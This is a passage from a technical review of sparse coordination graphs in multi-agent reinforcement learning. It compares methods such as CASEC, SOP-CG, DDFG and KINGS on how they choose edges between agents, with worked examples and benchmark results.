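3. No row has a variance above $\zeta_{ij}$, so the values of μ differ by at most $\sqrt{2m\,\zeta_{ij}}$.
4. If agent *j*'s gap is larger than this, removing the edge does not change its action.

With five actions and a payoff variance of 0.01, the limit is about 0.32. If an agent's other messages put one action 0.5 ahead of the rest, the agent will still choose it after the edge is removed, but an agent that is almost indifferent may switch. The guarantee holds only for trees, because removing an edge from a graph with cycles can also change the other messages.

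Dropping the edge lowers the estimated team value by at most $2\sqrt{2m\,\zeta_{ij}}$, or about 0.63 in the same example, if the team finds the exact greedy joint action on the remaining edges. This holds because any two cells of the payoff table differ by at most one change of column and one change of row. The limits for individual edges add up when a team drops many of them, and they apply to the learned payoffs, which may be wrong.

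### Six coordination tasks

Wang and colleagues built the Multi-Agent Coordination (MACO) benchmark to compare ways of choosing edges. They took classic coordination problems and made them harder, mostly by adding agents, time steps or randomness. The table shows the share of edges that CASEC removed in each task.

| Task | What the agents have to do | Edges removed |
|---|---|---|
| Aloha | Ten islands decide when to send radio messages. A successful message earns 0.1, and a collision between neighbours costs 10. | 80% |
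| Pursuit | Ten predators hunt five prey on a ten-by-ten grid. Two predators that catch a prey together earn 1, and a lone attempt costs 1. | 70% |
| Hallway | Agents walk along separate corridors without seeing each other. A group earns 1 if all its members reach the goal at the same moment. Groups that try to enter together lose 0.5 each. | 50% |
| Sensor | Fifteen sensors track three moving targets. Each scan costs 1, and a target earns 3, 4.5 or 6 if two, three or four sensors scan it together. | 90% |
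| Gather | Agents have to meet at one of three goals, and only those that start near the best one know which it is. The team earns 10 if all meet there, 5 if all meet at another goal and −5 if only some reach the best one. | 30% |
| Disperse | Twelve agents divide themselves among four hospitals. At each step one hospital needs a certain number of agents, and each missing agent costs 1. | 60% |

In the first four tasks, the team's reward is a sum over separate groups of agents. These tasks cover the four combinations of pairs or larger groups with fixed or changing dependencies. In Gather and Disperse, the reward has no obvious split of this kind. A fixed sparse graph is enough for any one episode of Gather, because all agents can coordinate with one that knows the best goal. However, the agent that knows it changes between episodes.

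Wang and colleagues chose the shares in the table by grid search, training teams with different numbers of edges to find the number that worked best. A new task would need its own search, because CASEC does not set this number itself. The researchers name this as a limitation and suggest that a future method could adjust the number of edges during learning.

The main comparison set CASEC against Deep Coordination Graphs on the complete graph and three methods without edges. CASEC clearly beat the methods without edges, which suffered from relative overgeneralization. It also beat the complete graph on most tasks, but the complete graph did better on Hallway. Järnefelt and colleagues later reran CASEC and Deep Coordination Graphs on the benchmark, with five training runs each, and also found that removing edges helped on most tasks.

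CASEC differs from a Deep Coordination Graph in both its edges and its sparseness loss, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the edges. Wang and colleagues ran a fairer test in a more detailed experiment, training complete, random and selected graphs with the same loss. The table shows the final scores with the sparseness loss on payoff variance, averaged over eight runs.

| Task | Complete graph | Random edges | Edges with the highest payoff variance |
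|---|---|---|---|
| Aloha | 49.9 | 37.1 | 49.4 |
| Pursuit | 4.76 | 4.72 | 4.83 |
| Hallway | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Sensor | 0.0 | 15.0 | 25.8 |
| Gather | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Disperse | 8.02 | 7.71 | 8.57 |

The selected edges reached a much higher final score than the complete graph on Sensor, a slightly higher one on Disperse, and about the same on the other four tasks. Scores on Pursuit had little room to differ, because there are only five prey and every method caught nearly all of them. On Gather, even random edges reached the same final score.

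Wang and colleagues conclude that most of the adaptive sparse graphs perform much better than complete ones. With the loss on payoff variance, this is true only on Sensor. On Aloha, the result depends on the loss. With a loss on the size of the utility difference, the complete graph scored only 35.7, while graphs with selected edges scored 41.8 to 52.5, depending on the ranking method. With either variance loss, the complete graph scored about 50, and the selected graphs scored 35.2 to 60.7. Still, matching the complete graph on Aloha with 80% fewer edges is useful when communication is limited, and the drop to 37.1 with random edges shows that the choice of edges matters there.

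On Hallway, the payoff-variance graph did worse than the complete graph mainly because it learned more slowly. In the detailed experiment, both ended near 1.00. Averaged over all of training, the complete graph scored between 0.46 and 0.51, depending on the loss, compared with 0.33 to 0.47 for the payoff-variance graph. Wang and colleagues explain that the dependencies in Hallway are fixed and involve whole groups, which a dense, static graph captures more easily. Changing the edges at every step helps little there, because the members of a group always need to coordinate.

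Scoring edges by the utility difference instead of the payoff corrects the problem with one-sided payoffs, but it changed results little in practice. With its matching loss, it scored 55.1 on Aloha, compared with 49.4 for payoff variance, and the two scores were within 2% of each other on the other five tasks. The results may be similar because the sparseness loss had already moved most individual effects into the utilities. Wang and colleagues recommend payoff variance because learning was slightly faster and steadier with it on average.

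Wang and colleagues also tried choosing edges from the agents' observations, with an attention network that estimates how important one agent's information is to another. This gave the best final score on Disperse, 9.45, but only 0.01 on Hallway. They note that the observations in Disperse reveal the full state of the game. An agent in Hallway sees only its own position.

### Why fewer edges helped the sensors

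The Sensor task gives the clearest evidence that a sparse graph can beat a complete one. It also produces relative overgeneralization. Each scan subtracts 1 from the team's reward, but adds 3 if a partner scans the same target. Scanning therefore changes the expected reward by 3*p* − 1, where *p* is the probability that the partner joins in, so it helps only if *p* is above one third. A partner that chooses at random among eight points and doing nothing would scan the right point one time in nine. The complete graph's final score is 0.0, which is what a team earns if no sensor ever scans.

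Fifteen sensors allow 105 possible edges, and CASEC kept about ten of them. Wang and colleagues examined the graph at one moment of the game and found that every edge involved sensors near a target. One sensor's own utility favoured target 1, but after exchanging messages it scanned target 2, the best choice for the team.

They then varied the number of edges in trained teams without further learning. For the team trained on the complete graph with DCG, neither the number of targets scanned nor the reward changed. Its payoffs had no effect on performance, so the sensors were in practice following their utilities alone. The team trained with CASEC did better as it got more edges. The first edges helped the sensors scan more targets, and later ones mostly stopped them from making useless scans.

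The second result suggests that the complete graph's failure seems to have come mainly from training rather than from max-sum. If cycles had disrupted the search, adding edges to the CASEC team should have made its decisions worse. When Wang and colleagues trained teams with different numbers of edges, performance on Sensor rose and then fell as the number of edges increased, while on Gather it levelled off.

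They suggest that a complete graph is useful only once the shared network can accurately estimate the payoffs of most pairs, which requires a larger network or more experience. Deep Coordination Graphs also averages payoffs over edges, which may contribute to the problem. With 105 edges, a payoff between two sensors next to the same target has about a tenth of the weight it would have with ten edges. The network therefore has to learn much larger payoffs for the few pairs that matter, while the utilities are easier to adjust.

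The sparseness loss helped CASEC rank the edges. Without it, the team earned less reward with only a few edges, which indicates that the highest-scoring edges were not always the most rewarding.

### Bad estimates and bad graphs

Because CASEC uses learned payoffs to select edges, an error in the payoffs can reinforce itself. If the network overestimates how much one pair's payoff varies, that pair's edge can replace one that the team needs. The team then chooses a worse joint action, gathers less useful experience and trains on a wrong target for the next state, which makes the new payoffs and the next graph inaccurate too.

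Random graphs avoid this loop because they do not depend on the payoffs, and the results on Aloha fit this explanation. Wang and colleagues measured the distance between each learning curve and a smoothed version of itself. With the sparseness loss on payoff variance, the distance was 0.22 for random edges and 0.81 for selected ones. It was 1.18 for the complete graph, whose edges never change, so changing edges cannot be the only source of unstable learning.

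CASEC has two remedies. One is a target network, which Deep Coordination Graphs also use in training. It is an older copy of the networks that is replaced only occasionally, so one bad update does not immediately affect the next.

The other remedy is to learn *action representations*, which reduce the errors in the payoffs themselves. On the StarCraft map MMM2, Wang and colleagues count 16 actions per agent, so an ordinary payoff network needs 256 separate outputs for each edge. With action representations, the network can apply what it learns about one action to others with similar effects.

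1. An encoder turns each action into a short list of numbers.
2. A second network receives this list, the agent's observation and the other agents' actions. It predicts the agent's next observation and the team's reward.
3. The team trains both networks for 50,000 time steps to reduce the prediction errors. Actions that change the game in similar ways end up with similar lists.
4. The encoder then stays fixed, and the payoff network uses its lists to estimate the value of each pair of actions.

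MACO tasks have few actions, so Wang and colleagues used action representations only in StarCraft. They tested them on the maps 5m_vs_6m and MMM2, with 70% of edges removed. CASEC's learning diverged on 5m_vs_6m without action representations. Adding them reduced prediction errors sharply, and by much more than the low-rank payoffs of Deep Coordination Graphs did.

CASEC beat Deep Coordination Graphs by a large margin on these maps, but most of the final difference came from the action representations. When Wang and colleagues added these representations to a complete graph, it performed about as well as CASEC after five million steps. The sparse graph still learned faster, but its lead shrank with more training.

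Järnefelt and colleagues tested two other StarCraft maps and gave action representations to every method with a graph. They removed 65% of edges on one map and 75% on the other, the highest levels at which CASEC or their own method still worked reasonably well. Teams without any edges performed strongly on both maps, and removing edges brought no apparent gain. The researchers also object that CASEC scores each edge without regard to the rest of the graph, so it can leave some agents disconnected and others in cycles.

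### Learned scores and task classes

Payoff variance is a fixed formula applied to learned payoffs. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) consider such rules too simple for complex environments. In *Influence Enhanced Sparse Coordination Graphs for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, they replace the formula with influence networks, which learn how important it is for two agents to work together. These networks take their input from the payoff networks, so inaccurate payoffs can still lead to a bad graph.

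They also make the payoff networks recurrent, so an edge's payoff can depend on what happened earlier. They add coefficients that keep the team's value stable when the edges change over time, since these changes can otherwise make training less steady. Suppose an edge adds 3 to the team's value at one step and drops out at the next. If nothing replaces those 3 points, the team's prediction error includes a difference of 3 that comes only from the change of graph.

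Zhang and colleagues report faster learning and more wins on StarCraft maps and MACO, with larger advantages in complex scenarios. A learned influence score could in principle be low for an edge with one-sided payoffs. However, the limits derived above for payoff variance do not apply to this score, because a low score does not by itself restrict how much the payoff can change with an agent's action.

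*TACTIC* (ICML 2026) keeps the variance-based pruning but makes it depend on the kind of task the team faces. This can matter when one team learns several tasks. Suppose two agents have to choose the same action in one task, with the matching payoffs above, and opposite actions in another, with the 4s and 0s swapped. If the two tasks are equally common and the network's input does not distinguish them, its best prediction is 2 in every cell. The payoff variance is then zero and the team drops the edge, although both tasks require it. A network with information about the task can learn the two tables separately, and the edge scores 4 in each.

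TACTIC gets its task classes from a vector-quantized variational autoencoder (VQ-VAE), a pair of networks that compresses an input, replaces the result with the nearest entry from a limited list of learned codes, and then tries to reconstruct the input. The inputs are trajectories, the records of what happened in past episodes, and the codes serve as the task classes.

*Trajectory-Class-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents TRAMA, a related method that uses trajectory classes without a pruned coordination graph. It groups trajectories into classes, then trains each agent to predict the current class from its own partial observations. The agent's policy receives a representation of the predicted class along with the observation. A plain VQ-VAE tends to use only a few of its codes, so TRAMA adds a loss to its VQ-VAE that spreads the codes across the situations the team can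 reach.

TACTIC also trains a class predictor, but freezes it before the agents start learning to act. The meaning of a class therefore cannot shift during policy learning, much as CASEC's action representations stay fixed during that stage. However, later training cannot correct the predictor, so if it confuses two tasks that need different partners, the agents may keep acting on the wrong class.

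TACTIC was tested on StarCraft battles and in SUMO, a traffic simulator. The abstract describes the results as "strong overall competitiveness", which is a weaker claim than winning on every task. Traffic control is a useful addition because changing one traffic light affects how many cars reach the next, whereas in the StarCraft battles teams without edges often do as well as teams with them.

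## Choosing a tree as part of the joint action (2022 to 2024)

CASEC limits the number of edges but not the shape they form, so cycles can still mislead max-sum. At ICML 2022, Yang and colleagues introduced self-organized polynomial-time coordination graphs (SOP-CG), which restrict the shape instead. The agents use only graphs on which a fast search always finds the best joint action, but they can switch to a different graph at every step. "Polynomial-time" means that the search's work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem size, measured here by the numbers of agents and actions.

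### Why complete graphs are hard to search

The argument for SOP-CG starts from a proposition that finding the greedy joint action on a complete graph is NP-hard, even approximately. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more than a fraction of order $\log A/\sqrt{A}$ of the best value, where *A* is the number of actions per agent. The proof encodes a known hard problem as a coordination graph.

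1. The puzzle has many variables, each with *R* possible values, and many constraints on two variables each. The aim is to satisfy as many constraints as possible.
2. Each variable becomes an agent with *R* actions. Each constraint becomes an edge with a payoff of 1 if the two actions satisfy it and 0 otherwise. Pairs without a constraint can get payoffs of zero, which completes the graph.
3. The value of a joint action is now the number of constraints it satisfies.
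4. In some puzzles, nearly all constraints can hold at once. In others, at most a share of the order of $\log R/\sqrt{R}$ can. For large *R*, telling the two kinds apart is NP-hard, and a fast search with a better guarantee would do exactly that.

Yang and colleagues also give a stricter limit, of order $\log A/A$, which depended on the Unique Games Conjecture, then an open problem. OpenAI released a proof of the conjecture on October 6, 2026, with a formal version for the proof checker Lean, as Scott Aaronson reported that month in *The Mathocalypse*, so the stricter limit now holds too. With 10,000 actions, and ignoring constant factors, the two limits are about 9% and 0.09% of the best value.

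These limits concern the worst possible payoffs and large numbers of actions. Agents in MACO have two to nine actions, so the proposition doesn't show that max-sum does badly there. Yang and colleagues therefore measured its accuracy on complete graphs of 2 to 18 agents with three actions each. Every payoff was −1, 0 or 1 at random, plus noise. For each team size, they compared max-sum with exhaustive search on 1,000 graphs. They allowed max-sum 100 rounds, although earlier work usually stopped before ten.

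Max-sum is exact with two agents, because the graph is a single edge, but its accuracy fell steadily as the team grew. Yang and colleagues plot accuracy on an axis from 50% to 100%, and the value lost in the worst tenth of cases on an axis from 0% to 20%. Random payoffs are probably harder to search than learned ones, because every pair matters equally and the payoffs on different edges are unrelated. In a real task, many pairs hardly affect each other.

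The other half of the proposition concerns graphs without cycles. On these graphs, the agents can find the exact optimum by passing tables along the edges, as in the three-agent chain, using on the order of $nA^2$ operations. Twenty agents with nine actions each have $1.2 \times 10^{19}$ joint actions, but they need only about 1,600 operations to find the best one.

### An imaginary agent picks the graph

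A fixed tree leaves out most pairs of agents. Yang and colleagues therefore add an imaginary agent, the coordinator, whose action is to pick a graph *G* from an allowed class. The team's value is the usual sum of utilities and payoffs, with only the edges in *G* counted. The greedy choice now covers the graph as well as the actions, and so does the maximum in the learning target:

$$Q^*(\tau,a;G) = \mathbb{E}\Big[r + \gamma \max_{G'} \max_{a'} Q^*(\tau',a';G')\Big].$$

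They use two classes of graph, pairings and trees. In a *pairing*, each agent has exactly one partner, except for one agent left without a partner when the number of agents is odd. A *tree* connects all *n* agents with *n* − 1 edges. The table compares the two classes for ten agents.

| Graph class | Edges | Share of edges removed | Possible graphs | Search for the graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairings | 5 | 89% | 945 | exact, order $n^3$ |
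| Trees | 9 | 80% | 100 million | greedy, at worst order $n^3A^2$ |
| Complete graph | 45 | 0% | 1 | none |

Zhang and Lesser's chain of four sensors can illustrate the choice of a pairing. Sensors 1 and 2 can together scan a target worth 40, sensors 2 and 3 one worth 60, and sensors 3 and 4 another worth 40. Suppose each scan carries a penalty of 5, and the team has correctly learned the penalties in the utilities and the rewards in the payoffs.

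1. The team gives each pair a weight, the most that the two sensors can earn together, including their utilities. For sensors 1 and 2, this is 40 − 5 − 5 = 30. For sensors 2 and 3 it is 50, and for sensors 3 and 4 it is 30. The other pairs share no target, so they do best by staying idle, for a weight of 0.
2. It adds up the weights in each pairing. The pairs have no members in common, so each can choose its actions without affecting the others.
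3. It takes the pairing with the highest total, and each pair carries out its best actions.

| Pairing | Total |
|---|---|
| 1–2 and 3–4 | 30 + 30 = 60 |
| 2–3 and 1–4 | 50 + 0 = 50 |
| 1–3 and 2–4 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

Taking the heaviest pair first would have given only 50. Larger teams have too many pairings to list (about 655 million for 20 agents), but Jack Edmonds's 1965 blossom algorithm finds the best one exactly.

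For trees, Yang and colleagues use a greedy search. It starts with no edges. At each step it tries every edge that would join two unconnected parts of the graph, works out the best joint action with that edge included, and keeps the edge that gives the highest value. It stops when all agents are connected. (Later methods also reach trees by pruning a complete graph.)

This search can go wrong in the same four-sensor example. It first adds edge 2–3, which gives a value of 50. None of the five remaining edges raises this value, so they tie. If the search happens to add 1–2 or 3–4, the next step can complete the chain and raise the value to 60. After any of the other three choices, the final tree lacks one of the two outer edges, and the value stays at 50. On Aloha, Yang and colleagues replaced the greedy search with an exhaustive one. The peak score was similar, but learning was more stable.

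### What a tree leaves out

Agents without a direct edge can still coordinate through a path in the tree. But a tree cannot contain a payoff for every pair among three agents, because the third edge would close a cycle.

Suppose three islands all interfere with each other's radio messages. Each broadcast adds 1 to the team's reward, and each pair that broadcasts at the same time subtracts 10, so the team does best when only one island broadcasts. A tree with edges 1–2 and 2–3 leaves out the penalty between islands 1 and 3. If the team used the true payoffs for those two edges, it would let islands 1 and 3 both broadcast, expecting a reward of 2 but receiving −8.

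Learning can correct the choice but not all the values. Suppose the team learns a utility of −9 for broadcasting and a payoff of 5 on an edge if at least one of its islands broadcasts. A lone broadcast from the middle island is then worth −9 + 5 + 5 = 1, and a broadcast from both ends is worth −18 + 10 = −8. Both values are correct, and the first is the best choice. However, a lone broadcast from an end island is valued at −4, although its true value is 1.

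Changing the tree from step to step makes up for missing edges if the team needs them at different times. Yang and colleagues assume that dependencies are sparse at any one step, even in long tasks whose dependencies together would not fit into a single sparse graph. This assumption suits hunters, who need a partner only when they are near prey, better than it suits the islands, whose dependencies all apply at once.

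Yang and colleagues tested this effect on Aloha by giving a Deep Coordination Graph fixed edges that match the task's real structure. It reached about the same peak as SOP-CG when it used max-sum to choose the greedy joint action, and did better than SOP-CG when it used exhaustive search. Max-sum's errors therefore reduced the team's reward on this graph, and so did SOP-CG's restriction to trees.

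### Does the best-looking graph have inflated values?

The state and rewards depend on the agents' actions, not on the coordinator's choice of graph, so a joint action has the same true value whichever graph the team uses to estimate it. If two graphs give different estimates for the same joint action, at least one estimate is wrong, and the coordinator always picks the graph with the higher estimate.

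This preference is often useful. If a graph lacks the edge between two hunters next to a prey, a joint attempt to catch it looks too risky. A graph with that edge gives the attempt its real, higher value, so the coordinator picks that graph. The preference is harmful when an estimate is too high by chance or when, as with the three islands, omitting an edge leaves a penalty out of the estimate.

Ordinary Q-learning already has an upward bias because it takes a maximum over actions whose estimated values contain chance errors, and SOP-CG adds a maximum over graphs. For example, four agents can be paired in three ways, and no two of these pairings share an edge. If each pairing has a true value of 10 and an estimate that is 1 too high or 1 too low with equal probability, independently of the others, the highest of the three estimates averages 10.75. With a discount factor of 0.99, an extra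 0.75 at every later step could inflate a value by up to 74.

Yang and colleagues reduce the bias with *graph relabelling*. Suppose the team took a joint action using graph A, which gives it a value of 10, and the learning target is also 10. The prediction error is zero, so nothing changes. But if graph B gives the same action a value of 14, that overestimate remains and can be the maximum used in a later target. Relabelling compares the target with the highest value that any allowed graph gives the action. The error is now −4, so the update lowers graph B's estimate.

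Without relabelling, SOP-CG was more likely to get stuck in poor strategies on Pursuit and on Tag, a chasing game described below, and its learning sometimes collapsed on Pursuit. Relabelling clearly improved performance on both. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they still cannot guarantee convergence. One difficulty is that all graphs share the same networks, so correcting the values for one graph also changes those for others.

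### Results with pairings and trees

The clearest demonstration is a game for groups of three agents. The members of each group change at random, and each agent knows which group it is in. At any time, only one group can play an action B, which lowers each agent's reward by 0.5 and brings a net gain only if all three play it. With five or more groups, the complete graph failed.

Seven groups of three make 21 agents, so a tree has 20 of the 210 possible edges and leaves out about 90% of them. Because a tree has no cycles, it can include at most two edges within each group, or 14 in total. SOP-CG found all 14, and the other six edges only connect the groups to each other.

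Only three agents can play B at a time, so the search for the greedy joint action should be small on any graph. The complete graph's failure therefore probably has more to do with learning payoffs for so many pairs than with max-sum. With five groups, only 15 of the complete graph's 105 edges connect agents in the same group.

SOP-CG with trees also worked in a version with five groups of four, where a successful group earns 3. An agent without edges would find B worthwhile only if $3p^3$ exceeded 0.5, where *p* is the probability that each of the other three also chooses B. *p* must therefore be above 55%, so agents that start by choosing evenly between two actions would learn to avoid B.

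Yang and colleagues used a version of Pursuit twice the size of MACO's, with 20 predators and ten prey. SOP-CG came close to the best possible return, while the complete graph fell short by more than twice as much. Pairings did better than trees because a catch needs only two predators.

The ranking was reversed on Tag, in which ten slower agents chase three faster opponents around obstacles. Trees did much better than pairings, and Deep Coordination Graphs and CASEC did about as badly as teams without edges. However, the opponents were also learning, so each method faced different opponents, and part of the gap may come from how well those opponents had learned to escape.

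The trees changed in understandable ways during a game of Tag. At the start, the agents formed three groups, one for each opponent. Later, two opponents moved into the same corner and only one agent could see both, so most of the team connected to that agent through edges that also passed on what it saw.

In an early version of the paper, Yang and colleagues investigated why the complete graph fails on Sensor. They first compared it with SOP-CG when each team learned from its own experience. They then trained both on the same 15,000 episodes, collected with a fixed line graph. SOP-CG did better in both comparisons, but the complete graph did better with the shared episodes than with its own. They concluded that max-sum's mistakes had led the complete graph to collect poor experience.

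The experiment supports the claim about poor experience but doesn't show that max-sum was the cause. A team with inaccurate payoffs also explores badly, even if it searches perfectly, and Wang and colleagues had found that the complete graph's payoffs on Sensor had no effect on its choices.

Yang and colleagues also ran Deep Coordination Graphs on two fixed graphs, a line with the agents in numerical order and a star. Both are trees, so max-sum is exact on them. These fixed trees beat the complete graph on some MACO tasks, even though nobody had matched their edges to the task. A line may also suit some tasks by chance. In Sensor, the 15 sensors stand in three rows of five, and if their numbers run along the rows, 12 of the line's 14 edges join neighbouring sensors. SOP-CG did much better than either fixed tree on Sensor, so being able to change the tree also helped.

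The early version of the paper reports that SOP-CG beat Deep Coordination Graphs and CASEC in four of six StarCraft scenarios and matched them in the other two. For a fair comparison, none of the methods used low-rank payoffs or action representations. But CASEC's learning had diverged on one StarCraft map without action representations, so the comparison used a weaker form of CASEC.

Training was also faster. The table gives the hours needed for a million steps on one graphics card, excluding the time for the simulator and for training the opponents.

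| Task | Complete graph | Trees | Pairings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pursuit | 6.5 | 6 | 4 |
| Tag | 6.5 | 3.5 | 3 |
| StarCraft (1c3s5z) | 5.5 | 5 | 3.5 |

Trees save little time in two of the three tasks because the team has to search for a tree first. In the worst case, this search takes more operations than max-sum on the complete graph, although Yang and colleagues skip many of these operations in practice. As in CASEC, the team also needs the payoffs of all pairs of agents before it can choose a tree.

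### Groups larger than two

Both of SOP-CG's graph classes contain only pairwise edges. In *Dynamic Deep Factor Graph for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Shi, Duan and colleagues (2024) allow larger groups and train a separate network to choose them. Their method, DDFG, represents the team's value as a factor graph, in which each local value function connects to the agents whose actions it depends on. A function connected to three agents is a hyperedge.

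At every step, DDFG chooses a joint action as follows.

1. A recurrent network summarizes each agent's history, as in a Deep Coordination Graph.
2. A *graph policy* takes these summaries and gives each local function a probability for every agent. The probabilities for one function add up to 1.
3. For each function, the team draws agents from these probabilities a fixed number of times. This number is the maximum group size. If the same agent comes up twice, the group is smaller.
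4. Neural networks estimate the value of each group's joint actions. Groups of the same size share a network.
5. The team adds a utility for every agent, which keeps the total more stable when the groups change, and searches for the greedy joint action with max-sum.

Three draws from ten equally likely agents give a group of three members 72% of the time, two members 27% of the time and one member 1% of the time. Training then makes some groups more likely than others.

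Larger groups need many more values. A group of three agents with 13 actions each has 2,197 joint actions, each needing its own value. To reduce this number, DDFG extends the low-rank approximation of Deep Coordination Graphs, writing each group's value as a sum of *K* products with one factor per agent. With *K* = 1, the network produces 39 numbers for this group instead of 2,197.

Shi and colleagues treat the graph as an action and train the graph policy with a policy gradient modelled on proximal policy optimization (PPO), because the gradient of the usual prediction error does not pass through the random draw of a graph. If the agents do better than expected with a graph, the policy becomes more likely to draw that graph again. A limit on how much a graph's probability can change in one update keeps training stable, and an extra term rewards the policy for trying varied graphs.

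Shi and colleagues judge each group by how its local value compares with a learned baseline, rather than by the whole team's value. This gives each group its own learning signal, but a group's local value can be high even when its members do not need to choose together. With the one-sided payoffs of the previous section, for example, one agent's good action would earn credit for the whole group.

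DDFG also lacks SOP-CG's guarantee that max-sum finds the best joint action, because its graph policy doesn't prevent cycles. Two groups that share two agents are enough to form one. A second network generates the graph policy's weights from the full state of the game, so agents that see only part of the state would need to be given the rest after training.

The main test was a hunting task in which at least three hunters next to a prey had to attack it together. Shi and colleagues set DDFG's maximum group size to three, which matched the task. With no penalty for a failed attempt, most methods found the best strategy, and DDFG was slower than others. With penalties of 0.5, 1 and 1.5, DDFG still learned the best strategy, while VDN and QMIX failed completely.

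Among the pairwise methods, the complete graph did better than the sparse ones. Deep Coordination Graphs learned to catch prey at every penalty, though more slowly than DDFG and with lower average rewards. SOP-CG and CASEC had more trouble as the penalty grew, and some of their runs failed altogether. Shi and colleagues blame the limits of pairwise payoffs, but these limits apply to the complete graph too. Missing edges may be part of the explanation, since three hunters around a prey form three pairs, and a tree can include at most two of them.

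A penalty of 0.1 per time step encouraged exploration. When the penalty for a failed attempt was 0.5, this time penalty helped SOP-CG, CASEC and some methods without edges find the best strategy in some runs, although most runs still failed. The time penalty was no longer enough when the penalty for a failed attempt was 1.

Shi and colleagues also tested DDFG on two StarCraft maps. It beat Deep Coordination Graphs on both, but only matched a version of QMIX that gives more weight to good joint actions and uses no edges. DDFG also learned slowly at first. Shi and colleagues explain that it needs time to find good groups, while the other methods don't get stuck because these maps cause no relative overgeneralization. A person still has to choose the maximum group size, and they plan to remove this requirement in future work.

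## Pruning without cutting agents off (2024 to 2026)

CASEC keeps the edges with the highest payoff variance, regardless of the graph's shape, while SOP-CG allows only pairings or trees. Järnefelt and colleagues proposed a method between the two, Kirchhoff Index Guided Sparsification (KINGS), which can keep any number of edges but takes the graph's shape into account. It is meant to avoid the isolated agents and cycles that CASEC can leave.

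An agent can become isolated even in a team of five, which has ten possible edges. Removing 60% of them leaves four, just enough to connect everyone. But any four agents have six possible edges between them, so the four highest-scoring edges can all be within that group. The fifth agent then has to choose its action alone, even if its edges scored only slightly lower than those kept.

### Edges as resistors

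KINGS measures an edge's part in cycles by its *effective resistance*, an idea from electrical circuits. If every edge is a wire with a resistance of 1, the effective resistance $\Omega_{ij}$ is the resistance between agents *i* and *j* through the whole network. It equals 1 when their shared edge is the only connection between them. Every detour lowers it, because current can flow along that route too. In a triangle, the direct edge has a resistance of 1 and the detour through the third agent has a resistance of 2, so the effective resistance is (1 · 2)/(1 + 2) = 2/3.

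The *resistance deficit* of an edge is $1 - \Omega_{ij}$, the amount by which other paths between $i$ and $j$ lower the resistance. It is 1/3 for each edge of a triangle and 0 for an edge whose removal would split the graph. In a connected graph, the deficits of all edges add up to the number of edges beyond those needed for a spanning tree, so an edge's deficit is roughly its share of the graph's cycles.

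For larger graphs, the team calculates the resistances from a matrix *L*, the graph Laplacian. Its diagonal gives each agent's number of neighbours, and it has −1 for every pair with an edge and 0 elsewhere. With *N* agents and a matrix Φ that contains only ones,

$$\Gamma = \left(L + \tfrac{1}{N}\Phi\right)^{-1}, \qquad \Omega_{ij} = \Gamma_{ii} + \Gamma_{jj} - 2\,\Gamma_{ij}.$$

(The paper has a minus sign before $\Gamma_{jj}$, which would give the edges of a triangle a resistance of −4/9. The version here matches the standard definition, as given in *Single-Chord Augmentation of Weighted Cycles for Algebraic Connectivity and Network Coherence* (2026).)

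KINGS then divides each edge's payoff variance $\zeta_{ij}$ by its deficit:

$$\xi_{ij} = \frac{\zeta_{ij}}{1 - \Omega_{ij}}.$$

Pruning starts with the edge with the lowest score. Suppose agents 1, 2 and 3 form a triangle and agent 4 is connected only to agent 3.

| Edge | Payoff variance | Effective resistance | Deficit | KINGS score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 5 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 15 |
| 2–3 | 4 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 12 |
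| 1–3 | 3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 9 |
| 3–4 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | infinite |

Pruning by payoff variance removes edge 3–4, which isolates agent 4 and leaves the cycle in place. KINGS removes edge 1–3, leaving a chain of all four agents, on which max-sum is exact.

The chain is not necessarily the better graph. By the inequality used earlier for payoff variance, if each agent has two actions, a message along edge 3–4 can vary by at most about 0.63 across the receiver's actions. Agent 4 therefore learns almost nothing about the others' plans, while the team gives up edge 1–3, whose payoff varies much more. If the payoffs are accurate, the team could easily lose more by dropping edge 1–3 than by dropping edge 3–4. Staying connected is more useful when an agent's edges were narrowly excluded, as in the team of five, or when a variance is low only because the team has not yet learned what the pair can do together.

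The deficit also affects the choice among edges that lie on cycles. If two triangles share an edge, that edge has a deficit of 1/2, and the four outer edges have deficits of 3/8. A shared edge with a variance of 3.2 scores 6.4, and an outer edge with a variance of 3 scores 8, so KINGS removes the shared edge despite its higher variance. Removing either edge leaves one cycle, but removing the shared edge leaves a cycle of four edges instead of three, so a message takes longer to return to its sender.

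### One edge at a time or in batches

In its basic form, the method starts from the complete graph, scores every edge, removes the lowest-scoring one and repeats. It has to recalculate the resistances after each removal because the alternative paths between agents have changed.

This procedure keeps all agents connected until it has removed a share of 1 − 2/*N* of the edges. No method could remove more without disconnecting some agents, because a tree connects *N* agents with the fewest edges, and it has *N* − 1 of the *N*(*N* − 1)/2 possible edges, a share of 2/*N*.

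1. If removing an edge would split the graph, there is no detour around it. Its deficit is 0 and its score is infinite.
2. A connected graph with more than *N* − 1 edges contains a cycle. Every edge on that cycle has a detour, so its score is finite.
3. The lowest score therefore belongs to an edge with a detour, and removing it leaves the graph connected.

The published proof covers only edges that lead to an agent with a single neighbour, but the argument also holds for an edge between two larger groups. Beyond this limit, the graph breaks into separate trees. Max-sum is still exact on them, but every remaining edge has an infinite score, so the formula can't be used to choose which to remove next.

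Each recalculation inverts an *N*-by-*N* matrix. Reducing a complete graph of 15 agents to a tree one edge at a time would take 91 inversions per decision. KINGS therefore removes edges in a few large batches, which could break the guarantee. In the four-agent example, removing the two lowest-scoring edges together would separate agents 1 and 2 from agents 3 and 4.

To prevent this, KINGS first finds the maximum spanning tree, the tree with the highest total payoff variance, and never removes its edges. One way to build this tree is to go through the edges from the highest variance to the lowest and keep each one that does not close a cycle. In the example, this keeps 1–2, 2–3 and 3–4.

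### Results with connected graphs

Järnefelt and colleagues first tested the search for the greedy joint action without any learning. They generated 1,000 complete graphs of 11 agents with three actions each and random payoffs, then removed between 70% and 100% of the edges. On each pruned graph, they compared the joint action that max-sum returned after 100 rounds with the best one found by exhaustive search. Max-sum was clearly more accurate on graphs pruned by the KINGS score than on those pruned by payoff variance. With 82% of edges removed, the KINGS graphs were trees and max-sum made no errors on them, but it still failed on more than 5% of the graphs pruned by variance.

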